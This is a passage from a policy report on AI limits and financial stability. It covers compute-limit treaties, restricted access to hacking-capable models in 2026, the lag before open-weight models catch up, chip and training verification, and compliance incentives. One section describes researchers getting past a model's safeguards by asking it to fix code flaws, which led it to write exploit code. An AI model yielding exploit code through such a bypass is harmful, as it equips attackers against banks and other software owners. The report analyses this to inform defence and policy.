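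The non-proliferation policy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would disrupt the AI boom least. It does not cap training by established companies, although chipmakers would lose some sales to stricter export licensing. It would also leave the debt unchanged.

### Objections and replies

AI is general-purpose, so a limit on compute can't separate a model that attacks banks from one that helps doctors. Scher and colleagues therefore propose exemptions, under which a technical body could allow larger training runs for safety tests, medical technology or self-driving cars. A model that detects payment fraud might qualify too. But a broadly capable model trained under a medical exemption might also turn out to be good at hacking, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did.

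Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Scher and colleagues reply that this is a reason to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model can already do catastrophic harm when someone runs it, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is much more intrusive. They wrote this in 2025. After the attacks in South Korea and GPT-6.2 Astra's test results, it may already be too late to stop before models can carry out cyberattacks on banks. Their argument is stronger for abilities that no model yet has.

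Critics also ask why states don't simply build better defences. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical software, but expect a period before then when attackers' models are good enough to exploit flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. The ESRB expects much the same. That gap is a good argument for a delay of some years while banks repair their systems, but it does not by itself support a halt of several decades. The case for the longer halt rests on the danger of superintelligence.

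A freeze on AI development could mean giving up large benefits. Suppose it removed a fifth of the 0.3 per cent a year that AI would add to productivity at the lower end of Lagarde's estimate. Output would be 0.06 per cent lower after one year, 0.12 per cent after two and about 0.6 per cent after ten. Suppose the freeze also cut the yearly chance of an AI-related financial crisis from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and that such a crisis would cost 20 per cent of a year's output. The average saving would be 0.1 per cent of output a year, so the freeze would cost more than it saved from the second year on. Different assumptions would change the result, but a long freeze is hard to justify on financial grounds alone. Scher and colleagues instead defend it as protection against extinction, and someone who shares their estimate of that risk would find these sums irrelevant.

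A treaty that tracks chips and interviews researchers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. They add that the alternative is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might gain unrivalled power, perhaps shared by no more than ten people. That comparison depends on superintelligence being near, because if it is far off, the new surveillance powers would be the more immediate threat.

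The agreement would also protect the companies that are ahead today. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while a newcomer could not legally train a rival on that scale. A European developer could not catch up while the ban lasted, so European banks would remain dependent on foreign companies.

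## Restricting access to AI models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government restricted access to models that are good at hacking, and China proposed its own controls. The restrictions kept these models from some banks as well as from attackers. Governments have not signed any treaty on who may use a frontier model.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before other developers had a similar model. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, mostly technology companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

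American banks were among the first to receive Anthropic's Mythos model. By 13 April, large Wall Street banks had it or expected it within days, and Trump administration officials were encouraging them to use it to look for flaws, according to The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic said that British financial institutions would get access within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). The first EU agency to receive it, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, had to wait until June (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

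On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. It named neither the members nor the countries, so outsiders can't tell exactly which countries' banks it left out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. A bank with two million customers would fall far short of that number, but a company that writes software for several hundred such banks might reach it. Many of the new members were software suppliers of this kind.

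In May Anthropic changed its terms so that Glasswing members could share their findings with community and regional banks outside the programme (American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*). A small bank could therefore benefit from Glasswing without joining it. The findings help with software that many banks use, but not with programs that a bank wrote itself, because nobody else has searched those.

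Access under OpenAI's Daybreak programme depends more on who the user is than on which model they want. Anyone could buy the ordinary GPT-5.5, and security teams that passed OpenAI's checks could get a version that refused fewer of their requests. A more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group from 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully restricted. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion may favour a security company over a bank that only wants to repair its own systems.

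Daybreak does less harm than Glasswing to a bank that is admitted to neither programme. The bank can still use ordinary GPT-5.5, which roughly matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, although the model will refuse some of its requests. Under Glasswing, the bank gets no Mythos model. In both programmes, a private company decides which banks may use the best tools to defend themselves, and no financial supervisor can overrule it.

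### The American export order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted Glasswing members could use it.

Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, sent Anthropic a letter. He wrote that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times, 2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

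The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American banks. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Few banks could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. If the same order had come a year after release, it could have stopped fraud checks at many banks at the same time.

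Lagarde was referring to this shutdown when she spoke in Venice on 17 June. The figure of 90 minutes comes from an automatic translation published by Il Sole 24 Ore. It can't have been the length of the suspension, because the models were still offline that day. She may have meant that they went offline within 90 minutes.

The legal basis was unusual. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including companies incorporated outside the United States and therefore every European bank. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies did not review the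 order and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told Congress no such review was required.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague, the law counts that as an export to the colleague's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its parameters or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that foreign rivals can train their own models if they collect enough of those answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing, because the rule on transfers inside the country exempts finished programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

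The company Legion Legaltech sued the US government on 23 June. The legal question of whether using a model counts as an export also matters for a future treaty, since the United States would probably meet its obligations through export controls. If use is not an export, the government could stop a company from sending a copy of a model abroad, but it might need a new law to stop the company from serving foreign customers.

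### The request that alarmed the government

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked the model to read a program and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could still get from a Chinese company. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger because it had fewer safeguards and much greater hacking ability, but Anthropic had already limited it to trusted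 partners. The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A bank's security team makes much the same request whenever it checks its own code. The model cannot reliably distinguish a program's owner from someone who wants to break into it, so a safeguard that stops attackers will often stop the bank too. Anthropic's remedy was to train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine programming. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

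Companies and governments also had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score close to zero for added ability. A government could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but it would need its own testers because developers should not score bypasses of their own models.

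### Who kept access, and how the order ended

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so some early Glasswing members kept that version. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed they had it, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. The agency was shut out less than two weeks after the news that Anthropic would admit it. Banks were among the organisations still using Mythos Preview (OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*), and some private companies continued to search for flaws.

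Access could also differ within one bank. JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models as American companies set geographical rules for using them, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. A bank with offices in 30 countries usually runs much of the same software in all of them, so unlike a bank with no American office, it can work around such a rule by moving the search for flaws to New York.

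On 26 June Lutnick eased the order, allowing organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The organisations that regained access this way were American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. The ESRB's July report describes access as revoked, which was no longer true of Fable 5.

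Europeans remained worried after the order ended. In September, Lagarde argued that Europe must produce AI itself, partly to preserve its autonomy (Reuters, *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns*, 2026). On 1 October, she still described American limits on European companies' access to the best models as a problem, according to Bentzien (*EZB/Lagarde*, 2026). Replacing old banking software takes years, so a bank would be unwise to plan that work around a model that a foreign government can withdraw at short notice.

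### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can download one that is just as good. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, copies spread as easily as encryption software did in the 1990s, and users can remove the safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured this delay by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June, matched a four-month-old model on short hacking tasks. On *The Last Ones*, the simulated network from the April tests, it matched only a model almost seven months old. Taking over a network is closer to what someone would need to do to rob a bank electronically, but the institute considers this result weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks.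 For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Neither estimate is a forecast, and AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Developers can also delay a release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's parameters so that it could finish its safety work (Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

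When a new model is far better at hacking, restricting access to it gives defenders time they would not otherwise have, even if freely available models catch up in four months. Some commentators still conclude that restrictions are pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had closed the gap. This is a good argument against restricting last year's models, but a weaker one against restricting a new model with such an advantage.

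### A bank with access and a bank without

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find serious flaws in banks' software, and an equally good open-weight model appears six and a half months later. A bank needs three months with such a model to find and patch its flaws.

| | Starts work | Finishes | Attackers get an equal model | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model, bank has access | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6.5 | None |
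| Restricted model, bank loses access after a month | Month 0 | Month 8.5 | Month 6.5 | 2 months |
| Restricted model, bank has no access | Month 6.5 | Month 9.5 | Month 6.5 | 3 months |
| No restriction | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 0 | 3 months |

A bank without access is exposed for three months whether or not the developer restricts the model. The restriction moves those months from the start of the year to the second half. A bank with access finishes its repairs three and a half months before attackers can begin, and would still finish before them if its access were interrupted for 18 days, as happened in June. If its old systems take eight months to repair, it is exposed for six weeks, compared with eight months for an equally slow bank that had to wait for access.

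The excluded banks can endanger the others. In the earlier example of 20 banks, the financial system could cope with four crippling breaches but not five. If 15 banks have access and finish their repairs, an attacker who downloads the open-weight model could still cripple the other five. At least 16 of the 20 banks need access for the delay to protect the whole system.

Banks without access still get some help, because they can install patches for flaws that others find in shared software. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. Well-equipped defenders who repair shared code may therefore reveal its flaws before other banks can protect themselves.

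Wider access also makes leaks more likely. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak in six and a half months is about 28 per cent with 50 organisations and 73 per cent with 200. A leaked account is less dangerous than a published model because the developer can close the account. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the best cybersecurity tools, too many for any developer to prevent leaks. By then, preventing misuse would depend mainly on the safeguards. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for Mythos-class models and knew of no other developer that did.

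### Buying time or building defences

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF don't think restrictions can replace durable defences. The UK institute puts more weight on using the delay well, and describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare.

The two positions are compatible if banks can use the delay to repair flaws, but many can't repair them as fast as models find them. By early June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Giving more banks the model would not help much if they all had to wait for the same few programmers to write the patches. Funding those programmers might do more for financial stability than restricting access for another month.

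A bank also has to start patching again with each new model. If two much better models appear in a year and each requires three months of repairs, the bank spends half the year patching. Compartments and separate backups also limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet, but they can take longer than six months to build, so a delay is still useful while the bank builds them.

Restricting access to buy time is hardest to justify when it stops defenders as well as attackers, as the American order did in June. The consultant Camille Stewart Gloster warned in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the suspension would cut short an early period of experiments in defence. A treaty could avoid this by guaranteeing access for central banks, payment operators and their software suppliers, and by requiring governments to give notice before withdrawing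 it. Governments would still need an exception for emergencies, which the United States would presumably have invoked in June.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would permit the kind of access that the American order blocked. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese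 AI* (2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the open-weight models that attackers have now. It could have more effect on future open-weight models, which would go through a simplified licensing process. Both estimates of the lag are based on Chinese models, and the Chinese government could lengthen the lag by refusing or delaying licences.

If the lag between the best American models and open-weight ones grew from six and a half months to a year, a bank with access to the American models could finish even eight months of repairs before attackers caught up. A bank without access would have to wait a year to start, because it would get its first capable model when attackers did, with the open-weight release. European banks outside the American programmes would be in that position unless Chinese companies let them use a model online to search for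 flaws, which would require sending the code of their payment systems to China.

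## Checking whether states comply with limits on AI

A government can enforce its export controls by inspecting its own companies. Under a treaty, it would also need verification, a way to find out whether the other members were keeping their promises. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to stop training large models if it suspected that the other was secretly continuing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims, and that the state does no large-scale AI work in secret. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weaker check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 per cent at hidden ones, the government will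 hide its data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of getting caught.

### Production and sales records

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start with the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. No international body tracks AI chips yet, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that member states could halt production wherever tracking failed.

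Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would be enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips each.

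Hidden chips would also keep working for years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, more than 95 per cent would still work after ten years, though old chips may fail more often.

Sales records become less reliable each time a chip changes hands. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checks on export documents as low, because people can forge documents and conceal who owns a company. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and through intermediaries in South-East Asia.

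On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this smuggling, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that Huang acknowledged the smuggling for the first time at the hearing. A treaty might work better than the present controls, because China has little reason to stop the smuggling of chips that its companies want, but as a member it would have promised to help.

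### Finding out where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation is no use for locating chips, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and people can fake them. In the main alternative, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its reply, which includes a code that proves the chip's identity. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

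Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer four milliseconds after querying it, the signal has covered at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow.

Researchers have built a basic tool for verifying the location of Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove where their chips are and supplies records for audits by the US Commerce Department. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push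 aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The chip industry's association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious than Foster. It recommends using timed messages to check location, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, but warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. For example, the method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in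 storage, and a determined operator can distort the timing.

Export controls and a treaty also differ in who has to trust the results. For export controls, the US government may accept servers that Nvidia runs, though CSET suggests that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run them instead. China would not accept servers run by Nvidia, so a treaty would need servers that both countries could examine.

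Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random by serial number and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Nobody uses this method for AI chips yet. Like the timed messages, it would show where a chip was but not what it had been computing.

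### Satellite images and electricity use

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see the power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. Governments can already monitor sites this way without anyone's permission. But the images don't show what happens inside a building, and some other industries use as much power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had turned one into a secret data centre.

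Smaller data centres are much harder to recognise. To see whether that matters, suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes

10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore need 29 days. The power figures below are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 chips.

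| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | How the site looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for its size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 289 days | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Sixteen chips, the most an owner could keep unregistered under the MIRI agreement, would need five years at this speed. The earlier estimate of two years was based on the assumption that the chips ran at their theoretical maximum.

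Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but none of those below. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Analysts would therefore probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, and they would have only a month to find it before the training run ended. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a site with 10,000 chips or more might escape notice if a government actively hid it.

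Better algorithms make detection harder every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years, and 100 chips could then train it in 32 days. Those chips could fit in a site the size of a shipping container, whereas the same training now needs a 1 MW data centre. If members lowered the treaty's limit to match, inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites.

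A higher limit would be far easier to check. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban only training above 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need about 79,000 chips and 79 MW of power to finish such a run within a year, and a site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites. But that limit would permit models trained with up to 250 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1.

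### Visits to declared sites

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare their serial numbers with the records. Governments already use such inspections to enforce export controls, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, though slow and expensive. However, in a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had arranged for inspectors to see non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the equipment runs and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate live video.

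No inspectorate could visit every site all the time. If k of N declared sites are cheating and inspectors visit n of them at random, the chance that they miss every cheat is about

(1 − k/N)^n

If one of 100 sites violates the limits and inspectors make 20 visits, choosing a site at random each time, the chance that they miss the violation is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If five sites violate the limits, the chance that inspectors miss all five is about a third.

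Repeated visits make inspectors more likely to catch a site that cheats. If they choose 20 of the 100 sites afresh each month, a site that cheats all year has a 7 per cent chance of escaping detection. But the training run on 1,000 chips takes 29 days, so it might face a single round of visits and have an 80 per cent chance of escaping. A run on 100 chips would last through about nine rounds and have a 13 per cent chance. Using fewer chips makes a site harder to see from outside, but the run takes longer, which gives inspectors more chances to catch it if they know the site exists.

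These figures assume that inspectors always recognise cheating when they visit. If they recognised it only half the time, the single cheat would escape one round of 20 visits 90 per cent of the time. If electricity records and sales data narrowed the suspects from 100 sites to 25, and inspectors always recognised cheating, the same 20 visits would catch the cheat 80 per cent of the time.

The formula doesn't cover undeclared sites. Inspectors could visit all 100 declared data centres every day and learn nothing about a secret one. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It therefore provides for challenge inspections, which a majority of its council could order. It also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If they could reach a suspected site as quickly, they might stop a 29-day training run halfway, but someone would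 first have to tell them where the site was.

### Records of what chips computed

Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing models, so an inspector who finds 10,000 chips still has to work out what they are doing. Thousands of chips constantly exchange updates when a company trains a large model, while small groups of chips can answer requests separately when customers use a finished one. The traffic between chips therefore helps inspectors distinguish training from use, but the difference has become less clear now that developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

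Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check:

- Security features inside the chips could log what they compute.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through.
- Sensors could measure electricity use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

Nobody has built a working meter that a government could trust on a rival's chips, though some of the parts exist. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already count their own operations. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

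Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work and check whether they get the same result. Suppose an operator divides a training run into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50 of them. By the sampling formula, inspectors who repeat 60 pieces at random, or 6 per cent of the computation, have only a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one. This works only if the same calculation gives the same result on different machines, which isn't always the case with AI models. It also can't reveal work that the operator left out of the declaration, so inspectors would still need the electricity measurements.

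Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A run on 1,000 chips for 29 days is below that scale, so a treaty with MIRI's limit would need more sensitive checks than they describe.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project know things that satellites can't detect, such as what a model is for and whether the declared records are true. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they don't depend on new technology. Ordinary intelligence work and interviews with staff also have long precedents in arms control.

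Whether anyone reports a secret AI project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87 per cent. With five people, it is only 5 per cent. Fear of punishment would lower these chances, especially in a dictatorship, so a treaty would need a safe way for witnesses and their families to leave the country. If AI agents take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, which would make a report less likely.

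### Why it is harder to check how people use AI

A large training run is the easiest AI activity to verify, but the activities that threaten banks are much smaller and look like ordinary business.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy network cost $168, which would rent one chip for 56 hours at $3 an hour. The training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 694,000 chip-hours, about 12,400 times as many.

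A trading agent needs even less compute. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. If an agent's model has 100 billion parameters and handles 10 million tokens a day, it does about 2 × 10^18 operations a day, which one chip could do in about an hour and a half at the speed assumed earlier. At that rate, the agent would take almost 1,400 years to use as much compute as the training run.

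| | Training run of 10^24 FLOP | Attack on a bank | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | A few | One |
| Duration | 29 days | Hours | All year, for part of each day |
| People who need to know | Probably dozens | Perhaps one | The firm's traders and engineers |
| Lawful activity that looks similar | Training a permitted model | A bank testing its own defences | Any other automated trading |

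Measurement errors that hardly matter when checking for banned training are far too large when checking how models are used. If sensors can account for the work of a data centre with 10,000 chips to within 1 per cent, the work of 100 chips could go unnoticed. In 30 days those chips could do about a tenth of the banned training run, which may be tolerable, but they could also carry out nearly 1,300 attacks that each use as much computing as GPT-6.2 Astra needed. Baker and colleagues also doubt that electricity sensors or personnel checks can reliably detect small-scale use of a powerful model.

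Reading what people ask a model to do would be a more direct check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that scans every request and answer for banned research, and similar software could scan for hacking. The software would work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes so few chips that inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. An attacker with an open-weight model and a few chips of their own would escape these checks.

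A perfect record of one trading agent's computations would show that it read the news and sold some bonds, but not that a hundred other agents were selling at the same moment. Financial supervisors could see this more easily than AI inspectors because exchanges already record who placed each order. However, trading records show a common trigger only after it has caused sales. To find the trigger before then, supervisors would have to ask firms for their agents' rules or test the agents in a simulated market.

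Inspectors could still help prevent attacks by checking the few companies that develop the most capable models, before those models reach millions of users. Baker and colleagues include rules requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, and then to filter requests and check answers. Inspectors could verify that the tests took place and that the filters were running on the developer's servers. This would make it harder to attack banks with models that companies sell online, as CyberCartel did in Latin America.

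Inspectors might also be able to confirm that a restricted model had not spread. Baker and colleagues mention a design in which the developer would encrypt the model so that only approved chips could run it, which would let inspectors account for all its uses. However, the technology is unfinished and can't help with a model that people have already downloaded.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

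An inspector with full access to a developer's systems could steal its models. Even a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable disk, so a careless inspection could spread the model that a treaty was meant to contain. Developers also want to protect their training methods, and their customers' data passes through the same chips. Inspection is a particular risk for a bank that has used a model to search its payment software for flaws, because the record of that work lists ways to attack the bank.

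Some checks reveal very little confidential information. Timing a chip's reply to a message shows roughly how far away the chip is, but nothing about the data on it. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It also includes more intrusive checks, in which inspectors would examine training data under supervision, with a log of who saw what and protection against copying. The inspectorate could tell other members about a declared training run only if it found a violation.

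Some technical designs try to keep the owner's secrets even from the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code, but it is impractical to work out the data from the code. Inspectors could keep the fingerprints while the owner kept the data. If inspectors later wanted to check part of the work, the owner would have to produce data that matched the fingerprint, and so could not substitute something harmless.

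The checking could take place on a small cluster that both sides had examined and physically secured. The cluster would repeat the chosen work and report only whether the results matched. Rival governments have not accepted any existing version of the device or the cluster. The device would also supply only the evidence, so someone would still have to judge whether the work was legal.

Each government would also have to trust the equipment. American officials would suspect a Chinese device of copying data, and Chinese officials would suspect an American one. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips, even though the bill does not require a kill switch (*The Chip Security Act*). A device that can only record is easier to accept than one that can also shut chips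 down.

The simplest way to protect secrets is to exempt small users from checks. Baker and colleagues limit their checks to very large computing projects partly for this reason, and they also see the limit as a safeguard against governments that want too much power. Under this limit, foreign inspectors would not read most banks' AI requests. But it would also exempt nearly everyone who might use AI to attack a bank, and closing that gap would mean monitoring millions of lawful users to find a few criminals.

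## How states could be brought to comply

Inspectors can find out that a state is breaking an AI treaty, but they can't make it stop. A government will comply only if it expects to do better by complying than by cheating.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to limit their most advanced AI or race ahead with it. Each number is how much an outcome is worth to a state.

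| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to mutual racing, worth 2. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races, so both race. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

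Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and a state that they catch loses F. Cheating on a restrained rival then pays 4 − pF on average, while restraint pays 3. Restraint therefore holds only if

p × F ≥ 1

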